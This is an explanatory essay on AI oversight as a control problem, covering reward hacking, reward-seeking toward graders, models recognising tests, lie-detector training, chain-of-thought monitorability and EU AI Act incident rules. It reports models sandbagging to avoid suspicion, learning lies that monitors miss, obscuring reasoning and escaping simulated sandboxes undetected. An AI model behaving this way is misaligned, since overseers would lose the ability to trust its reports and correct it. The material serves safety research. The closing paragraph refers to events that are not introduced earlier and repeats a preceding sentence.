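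They also prove that if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, methods that train on the highest-scoring of several answers make misalignment more common by generating more answers to choose from. Suppose that half of a model's answers get a high score, and that 30% of these are misaligned, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall rate is 20%. Picking the better-scoring of two answers raises it to 25%, and picking the best of four raises it to about 29%. A developer can estimate the relationship between score and misalignment before training.

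In the experiments, however, the relationship was usually weak, and training on a single unselected answer often reduced reward hacking just as much. Sycophancy rose by 20 points in Llama models that started without instruction training but hardly changed in those that started with it. In a few runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to test for safety after consistency training as well as before.

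Internal measurements may give an earlier warning. When only 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature grow stronger while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. In those experiments, misalignment appeared in the test only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before narrow training could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. But researchers found the toxic persona feature by studying a problem they already knew about, and a different fault may involve different features.

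Inspecting the training data is less reliable. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written texts about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas AI-generated questions and answers based on the same texts did. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and found that training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned, which a person reading the numbers would not have expected.

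### Spillover and correction

The difference between spillover and correction is easiest to state for one small training step. Suppose that the step has length *ε* and moves the weights in the direction that raises the score fastest. Let *φ* be the angle between this direction and the one that would improve some unmeasured behaviour fastest, and let *s* be how steeply that behaviour improves in its own best direction. The step changes the unmeasured behaviour by approximately

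*ε* *s* cos *φ*.

The behaviour improves if the angle is less than 90 degrees, stays the same at 90 and gets worse above 90. The training procedure takes the same step in all three cases, because it calculates the step from the score alone. The angle can change during training. In the earlier example of clarity and accuracy, rewarding clarity at first improved the answers but later made them worse.

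Correcting a behaviour requires the next action to depend on what happened to that behaviour. By that standard, Chen and colleagues' study corrected excessive refusal. A check measured it and rejected models that refused too much, so the agents had to find methods that avoided this. Instruction-following was also checked, but only a larger drop would have triggered that check.

The improvement on the hidden benchmarks was spillover. The agents never received those results, so they would have carried on unchanged if the hidden scores had fallen. But the researchers would have noticed and could have chosen different feedback benchmarks for the next run. That would have been a correction, with the researchers as the controller and the hidden benchmarks as their sensor.

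## What changes when the system can recognise or influence its sensor?

A house heats up the same way whether or not a thermometer is measuring it, but a language model may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Its training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and during reinforcement learning a grader, usually a program, scores its performance on tasks.

A system that can recognise or influence its sensor creates three separate problems. A model may recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use. Training may reinforce whatever the grader scores highly, including behaviour the developer never wanted. And a model trained against a monitor may keep the fault the monitor was meant to detect, but in a form the monitor misses.

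### Recognising a test

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

These figures do not show that the test results were wrong. A model might consider that it is being tested just as often in real use, or it might behave the same whether or not it considers this. To find out, evaluators have to vary how much a situation looks like a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

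*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes evaluators who planted false labels in some of GPT-5's tasks, giving the type of evaluation or the desired behaviour. GPT-5 refused more often when the label mentioned dangerous cyber capabilities or gave refusal as the desired behaviour, but its final answers rarely mentioned the label. A developer who relied on such a test would have overestimated how cautious the model was without the label.

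Evaluators can also suppress a model's recognition of tests by changing its activations. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, notes that evaluators later changed Claude Mythos Preview's activations in alignment tests. It argues that outside evaluators need the same access to a model's internals, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

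A simple calculation shows why it helps to test at two levels of recognition. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *m* of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction *a* of the tests, they show a misbehaviour rate of

*m*(1 − *a*).

If *m* is 10% and *a* is 90%, the tests show a rate of 1%. If evaluators reduce *a* to 40%, the rate rises to 6%. Extending a straight line through these two results to *a* = 0 gives the true rate of 10%, which no test measured directly. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well evaluators measure *a*, and the estimate will be too high if changing the activations also makes the model more careless in general. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate is zero whatever *m* is.

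A model can also influence a test's result directly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task may appear to have a skill it lacks. A model can also lower its own score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

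### Siding with the grader

A model that does what its developer wants behaves the same as one that does whatever earns a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Training cannot distinguish between the two models, for the same reason that a controller cannot distinguish between two plants with identical sensor readings.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs about the grader:

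1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round.
3. They gave both copies the same coding task, in which the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

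The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might treat that as a test. They applied the method to earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
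| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the large change was the fall to 9%, as the model became honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that training had fixed the problem, even though the model's behaviour still depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

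Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also followed the preferences attributed to the grader, on matters such as quotation marks, more than the earlier versions did. When the conflict in the documents was between two authorities other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues found a gap of 86 points in favour of the grader in a model that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 points in the unmodified model.

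These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the product OpenAI released. The trend also varied between evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning does not always make a model side with its grader, although one failed replication cannot show whether the model, the tasks or the amount of training explains the different result.

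The tendency is hard to correct where it exists. Developers usually fix a bad proxy by adding correctly scored training examples in which the proxy and the real goal disagree. But a model that can predict the new scores will do well on these examples without changing its general strategy. Højmark and colleagues suggest that punishing bad behaviour might change only the model's beliefs about what earns a reward in that setting.

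### Why some traits spread

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward does not mention it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Leaving out a term for changes that selection does not cause, the equation is

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*.

Here *z* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, *w* measures how strongly training reinforces the answer, and Cov is the covariance between them.

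Suppose that in 10% of its answers, a model guesses what the grader will check. Those answers succeed 80% of the time, the rest succeed 60% of the time, and each round of training reinforces answers in proportion to their success. The average success rate *w* is 0.62 and its covariance with guessing is 0.018, so guessing becomes 2.9 percentage points more common after one round. After ten rounds, it occurs in 66% of answers. The paper reports a test of the same principle on a simple simulated policy with 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with the reward and rarer if they correlated negatively.

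*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more detailed framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a developer divides 1,000 training steps equally among 100 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 10 steps of reinforcement, while guessing what the grader will reward can get all 1,000.

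Chen and colleagues' experiments suggested that a variety of benchmarks averages out the quirks of each one, but it does not average out a strategy that exploits all of them. Doing the task well also works on every benchmark. The prediction is that broad strategies beat narrow ones, so whether variety makes a model better depends on whether doing the task well earns more reward than exploiting the benchmarks.

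### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a monitor's results affect training. They imagined a company with cheap raters, who prefer a lie if they do not notice it, and expensive raters, who always prefer the truth. The company trains a lie detector on a few expensive ratings, then uses it to decide which other answers the expensive raters should review.

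The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contained background information, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicted the background. In one, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The detector was a weighted sum of a model's activations, trained on 5% of the examples. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in most experiments.

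Simulated ratings gave 2 points to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that it caught. Cundy and Gleave then trained models by two methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each question and a reward model scores them. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers and never receives scores for its own answers. The table gives three of their results.

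| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Models trained with GRPO lied in most of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. For models trained with DPO, the lying rate stayed below 25% with realistic detectors.

The scoring rule alone does not explain where GRPO's results changed, because a detector's misses are not random. A model that tries many answers and receives a score for each can learn which kinds of lie get through, and those earn 2 points every time. DPO gives a model much less opportunity to learn this. If the misses were random and the detector caught a fraction *p* of lies, a lie would earn 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p* points on average, and lying would beat the truth only if *p* were below one-third.

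The rate of lying also depended on the penalty for moving away from an honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate close to zero, whereas with a weak one the model told undetected lies about 90% of the time. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

Cundy and Gleave could tell honesty from evasion because they had another sensor, GPT-4o. It judged whether each answer was deceptive and agreed with human judgements 91% of the time. At the threshold used in training, the detector passed almost all the answers from the GRPO model that lied 93% of the time. Many of these answers still had higher lie scores than truthful ones, so a stricter threshold would have caught some of them but also raised more false alarms.

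The study used one dataset and simulated raters, and its models already had some honesty training. Larger models may allow more accurate detectors, but those models may also learn from fewer missed lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, a strong penalty, and additional monitoring that is not used in training.

### Visible reasoning as a sensor

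Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and this can reveal a plan that the action alone does not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring the reasoning worked far better than monitoring only actions and final answers. But when Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, its reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. Cundy and Gleave compare this result to their own.

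In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

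One such property is the need to write reasoning down. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up for tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

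AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes monitors as a core approach to stopping an agent before it causes harm.

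A model's written reasoning can become a worse sensor even if nobody trains the model against a monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models do more reasoning without writing it down as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lowering it is a basic aim of training. Some changes to a model's design also increase unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call unwritten reasoning and this control imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

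Developers already rely on a model's written reasoning as a sensor. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI bases key evidence of Astra's alignment on reading its reasoning, although OpenAI reports that this reasoning has become much harder to monitor. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a way to improve the sensor without training against it. They reward reasoning that carries information about the model's own output, measured the same way as the information a controller gets from a sensor. The training uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so it does not directly reward a model for looking innocent. It made three models easier to monitor after their reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to obscure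 its reasoning from a monitor.

### The dilemma of a held-out sensor

Cundy and Gleave advise keeping some monitoring out of training. A held-out evaluation can correct a model only if the developer acts on the result, but changing the model in response turns it into a feedback evaluation.

How much less useful a test becomes depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 candidate models deceive users, and a held-out test catches 16 of them with no false alarms. If the developer rejects those 16, only 4 of the remaining 84 are deceptive, which lowers the rate from 20% to about 5%. But all 84 pass the test, so it cannot help to find the last 4. Suppose instead that the developer trains the 16 until they pass, and that half of them stop deceiving users while the other half only stop triggering the test. Then 12 of the 100 models are still deceptive, and all 100 pass the test.

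One compromise is to act on the scores only rarely. Suppose a repair never removes the fault but has a 5% chance each time of making the model pass. A developer who tries it once has a 5% chance of being misled, which rises to 64% if they try up to 20 times and stop at the first pass. Training on the scores allows far more attempts. Even a small reinforcement learning run of 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, uses 51,200 scored answers.

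Developers can also fix the cause of a fault without rewarding a better score. If a monitor reveals that a model cheats on a coding exercise with faulty tests, the developer can repair the exercise and train again without penalising the reasoning that revealed the cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that even this may put selection pressure on the reasoning over several training runs. The developer repairs only the exercises where the monitor detects cheating, so cheating that leaves no trace in the reasoning is more likely to survive.

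OpenAI tries not to grade models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some runs for released models. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors worked, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

A third compromise is to replace a test once it has influenced a decision. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they relied on Petri after using their hidden benchmarks to choose between methods. The replacement has to be independent of the old test. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that developers may reinforce an evaluator's blind spots if they revise it using outputs it previously selected. A new test also helps less if the model can recognise tests in general.

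### Do models become more honest?

Training for honesty can work, sometimes with broad effects. In 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved models on several alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The trained model improved in subjects the training had not covered and became more resistant to prompts that gave it a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for them or because they had less room to improve.

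A developer would expect a model that had become more honest to do better in new subjects, but a model that was good at guessing what graders reward might do better too. Experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether good behaviour learned under oversight carries over to real use. Højmark and colleagues' method could help settle the question for a particular model. If the model stays honest after learning that the grader rewards lying, grader-seeking is unlikely to be the explanation.

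Cundy and Gleave had more direct evidence, because the background information in each example showed which answers were true. The models trained with their most accurate detectors were mostly honest, even though an undetected lie would still have received a higher reward than a true answer.

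## How can missing sensors be found and added?

Developers of real systems rarely have a list of true answers like Cundy and Gleave's, so they have to search for faults that their current tests miss.

How to search for a missing sensor depends on whether the available signals already contain evidence of the failure. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls blindness to a failure incidental if those signals could reveal it but nobody has set up the right check, and structural if no calculation on them could distinguish the failing system from a healthy one.

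Some gaps in what a system measures are incidental and can be closed with a new check on existing data. On flight 1951, comparing the two altimeters would have exposed the fault that the autothrottle missed. A filter that looks for personal information in a model's answers is another such check. Other gaps are structural and need a new kind of measurement, because more data of the same kind will not help. In the CUDA task, for example, no number of choices by the raters could show how much they minded hidden errors.

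Whether a gap is structural or incidental depends on which signals count as available. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. One faulty line replaced a correction for each token with an average over the whole sequence. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, fell as usual even though the updates were wrong. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with the specification of another model, DeepSeek-V3. Bajaj calls the gap structural because no measurement made during training could have revealed the bug. But anyone could read the code, so a team that counts code as a signal would call the gap incidental. Listing everything that people can already inspect, including code, logs and complaints, is therefore a useful step before building a new sensor.

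### How many sensors does a system need?

Ashby's law of requisite variety, published in 1956, seems to offer an answer. Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines, living things and organisations), used "variety" to mean the number of states something can be in.

Suppose that twelve faults can occur in a system, that a repair team has three possible responses, and that no response leads to the same outcome for two faults. Any given outcome can then occur for at most three faults, one for each response, so the twelve faults lead to at least four different outcomes. The team can get the outcome it wants for at most three faults. To get it for all twelve, it needs at least twelve responses.

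The law sets a minimum number of responses, not sensors, but a controller's sensors limit how many responses it can use. If the team has twelve responses and its only test returns "pass" or "fail", it can use only two of them, one for each result, and at least six different outcomes remain. Adding tests that always pass or fail together with the first would not help, even if there were a hundred in total, but a single sensor with twelve distinct readings could be enough.

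Sensors need to distinguish between disturbances only when those disturbances require different responses. A thermostat compensates for an open window, a cold wind and a weak furnace by measuring one temperature, because the right response to all three is more heat.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) treat requisite variety and a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention as separate requirements for control. They count how strongly and how often a system can intervene as part of its variety. A company that could detect fifty kinds of fault but could only release or withhold a model would still have very little variety.

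### Tracing a release decision step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in a control loop before an accident happens. Many older methods look for parts that might break. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that STPA can also find cases in which every part works properly but the system still causes a loss.

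Consider a company that is deciding whether to release a new version of its chatbot. STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. One loss is injury to a user who follows dangerous advice. The corresponding hazard is a public chatbot that encourages users' harmful plans.
2. Draw the control structure. A release committee can release the new version, restrict it or restore the old one. Its feedback comes from safety tests, a trial with a few users and the comments of expert testers.
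3. List the unsafe control actions. The committee might fail to restore the old version when the new one is dangerous, release a dangerous version, release a version before the tests finish, or end the trial too soon.
4. Work around the loop to find out how each unsafe action or hazard could arise.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI agent that writes code inside a typical leading AI company. The researchers reconstructed the company's controls from public documents. Their control loop has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent, which changes the company's code.

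They identified 22 unsafe control actions. A language model then generated about 250 scenarios that could lead to them, and a second instance of the model grouped the scenarios into 35 types. The table shows the number of types for each place where the loop fails, with examples from the chatbot release.

| Where the loop fails | Example from the chatbot release | Types in the coding-agent study |
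|---|---|---|
| The controller has correct feedback but acts unsafely | Testers report flattery and the committee overrules them | 10 |
| The feedback is missing, wrong or late | Nobody tests for flattery | 9 |
| The action does not reach the plant | An order to restore the old version misses some servers | 7 |
| The plant does not respond as expected | The old version flatters users too | 9 |

Only nine of the 35 types concern feedback, so a company that fixed every sensor would still face the other 26. The counts do not measure how often each type occurs, and another analyst might group the scenarios differently.

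In one of the nine, the feedback is accurate but measures a property that only correlates with the important one, which is the proxy problem again. In others, the signal exists but is waiting in a queue, buried in routine data or missing from the screen the engineer normally watches. These gaps are incidental, and some may be easy to close once somebody has listed them.

Late feedback is harder to fix. In the public documents that give a figure, people review a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that immediately starts another session and acts every ten seconds will take about 180 more actions before anyone reviews the first session.

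Carlucci and colleagues also checked whether companies' published safety frameworks describe complete control loops. The frameworks name a group that can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. They mention a power to pause or restrict a model, but not who holds it. Companies may have assigned that power privately, but an outsider cannot tell whether a warning would reach anyone able to act on it.

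A sensor that works today may also get worse through ordinary use. If one team sets the rules for engineers, agents, code review and monitoring, pressure to work faster can loosen all four sets of rules at once. A monitor adjusted for one model may work poorly on the next. If an agent writes many of a project's tests, its later work may be judged against its own earlier mistakes. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to act on an alert, how many code changes each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the rules have built up.

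Carlucci and colleagues did not observe a real company, so all these findings are possibilities for a company to check. The method also depends on which hazards the people, or the language model, can come up with.

### Audits, red teaming and interpretability

In an open-ended audit, the auditor tries many situations and investigates anything odd. This can reveal a fault that no test was designed to find, if the fault appears in one of those situations and the auditor recognises it. In their Petri audit, Chen and colleagues found more deception in a model that had improved on all of its feedback benchmarks.

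Red teaming is better for finding faults that ordinary questions seldom trigger. A successful attack shows that a fault exists, but not how often users will meet it, because attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, note that an attacker can spread a harmful goal across several innocent-looking messages. An agent may also store misleading text in its memory and treat it as fact in a later session. Tests of single answers miss both problems, so the paper recommends testing whole interactions over time. It is a perspective piece and does not measure how common these failures are.

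Interpretability adds a different kind of measurement, so it can sometimes close a structural gap. Two models may give the same answers in every test but have different activations. For example, OpenAI's toxic persona feature grew stronger while the score on the misalignment test was still 0%. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had already studied misaligned models. Carmichael's probes also detected almost nothing in some networks. For now, interpretability is more convincing as an early warning of a known kind of fault than as a way to rule out unknown ones.

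None of these methods corrects anything by itself. A red team's report leads to a correction if the developer retrains the model or restricts its use, and then tests whether the change worked. If the developer blocks only the prompts in the report, slightly different prompts may still trigger the same fault.

### What does a clean test result prove?

Suppose that a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a single failure. If it fails each test with probability *p*, the chance of this result is

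(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Setting the chance of a clean result to 5% gives a failure rate of *p* = 0.03%. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so 0.03% is an upper bound with 95% confidence. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
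|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But the bound covers only failures that the scoring method counts. If the method catches a random half of all failures, the bound on the total rate doubles to 0.06%. If it never counts flattery as a failure, even a large number of clean results puts no limit on how often the model flatters people.

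The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%. The bound is also looser for small groups of users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a representative set of 10,000 tests includes about 200 that resemble their conversations, so the bound for those users is about 1.5%.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, show how much test conditions can matter. They put 401 questions from two bias and safety benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through the API, which other programs use to access the model, each with web search on and off. They asked each question three times in each of the four conditions, which gave 4,812 responses.

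Turning on web search reduced accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. For up to 21% of questions, three attempts under the same conditions did not all give the same answer. The model also refused some questions in one setting that it often answered in another. Accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 points between the website and the API, so API tests still provide useful evidence about the website. But a developer who tested only through the API, without search and with one attempt per question, would have missed most of this variation. The study covers one model and only questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

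### Sampling real conversations

Reviewing a random sample of real conversations avoids the mismatch between test conditions and actual use. It can reveal faults that depend on real users, tools and settings, including faults no test designer thought of.

Rare faults still take a long time to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault, reviewers need to read about 3/*p* conversations, where *p* is the share that contain it. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used describe human reviewers examining tens of cases a week. At 50 a week, reviewers would need about 600 weeks to have that chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000.

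An automated monitor can make this much faster. If one in 100 flagged conversations contains the fault, reviewers need to read about 300 of them, which takes six weeks. But reviewers who see only flagged conversations will never find kinds of fault that the monitor misses, and Carlucci and colleagues list such automated filtering as a hazard. Reviewers can reduce this risk by spending part of their time on a random sample.

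Some faults do not show in a conversation at all, because the evidence arrives later, as it did with the sepsis model's alerts.

### Incident reports and the EU's AI Act

Incident reports can reveal failures that every test and monitor missed, including those that come from how an organisation uses a system. But the harm has usually happened by the time one is written.

Chapter IX of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data about those systems after release. This monitoring is meant to identify any need for corrective or preventive action.

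The European Commission's text of *Article 73* sets time limits for reporting serious incidents. The general limit is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The authorities have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

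These deadlines run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If a hiring system discriminates against applicants and nobody notices, nobody will report it. The law therefore helps ensure that people act on known incidents, but finding unknown ones depends on the quality of the monitoring.

Little of this is working yet. The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but it will cover little until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk also apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules, partly because technical standards were not ready, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply to a list of sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such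 as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

The omnibus also gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

Once the rules apply, the law provides strong actuators. For most high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, incident reports will go to the EU's AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the official text of the omnibus, lets the Office fine a company, order it to comply, and add daily penalties if it ignores the order. The Office can also withdraw or recall a system.

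An ordinary chatbot is not usually high-risk, so Article 73 might not cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. But a change in tone may slightly harm many people without causing any single event that anyone recognises as a serious incident.

### Outside assessors

Outside assessors can look for gaps in a company's sensors and check whether its public claims match its internal data. Staff may have stopped noticing such problems or may have reasons not to report them.

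Assessors' findings depend on what the company shows them. Carlucci and colleagues could see from public documents that the published frameworks left out parts of some control loops, but they could not tell whether monitoring had become laxer over time, because only the companies have those records.

One proposal is for companies to publish summary figures and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, because publishing everything could expose details that an attacker could use.

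Even with access, assessors who can only investigate and publish depend on the company, its customers or a government to correct the problems they find.

Five days later, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models, so it is unclear whether METR's finding influenced the decision. Assessors who can only investigate and publish depend on the company, its customers or a government to act on what they find, whereas bank examiners usually work for a regulator that can order a bank to change.
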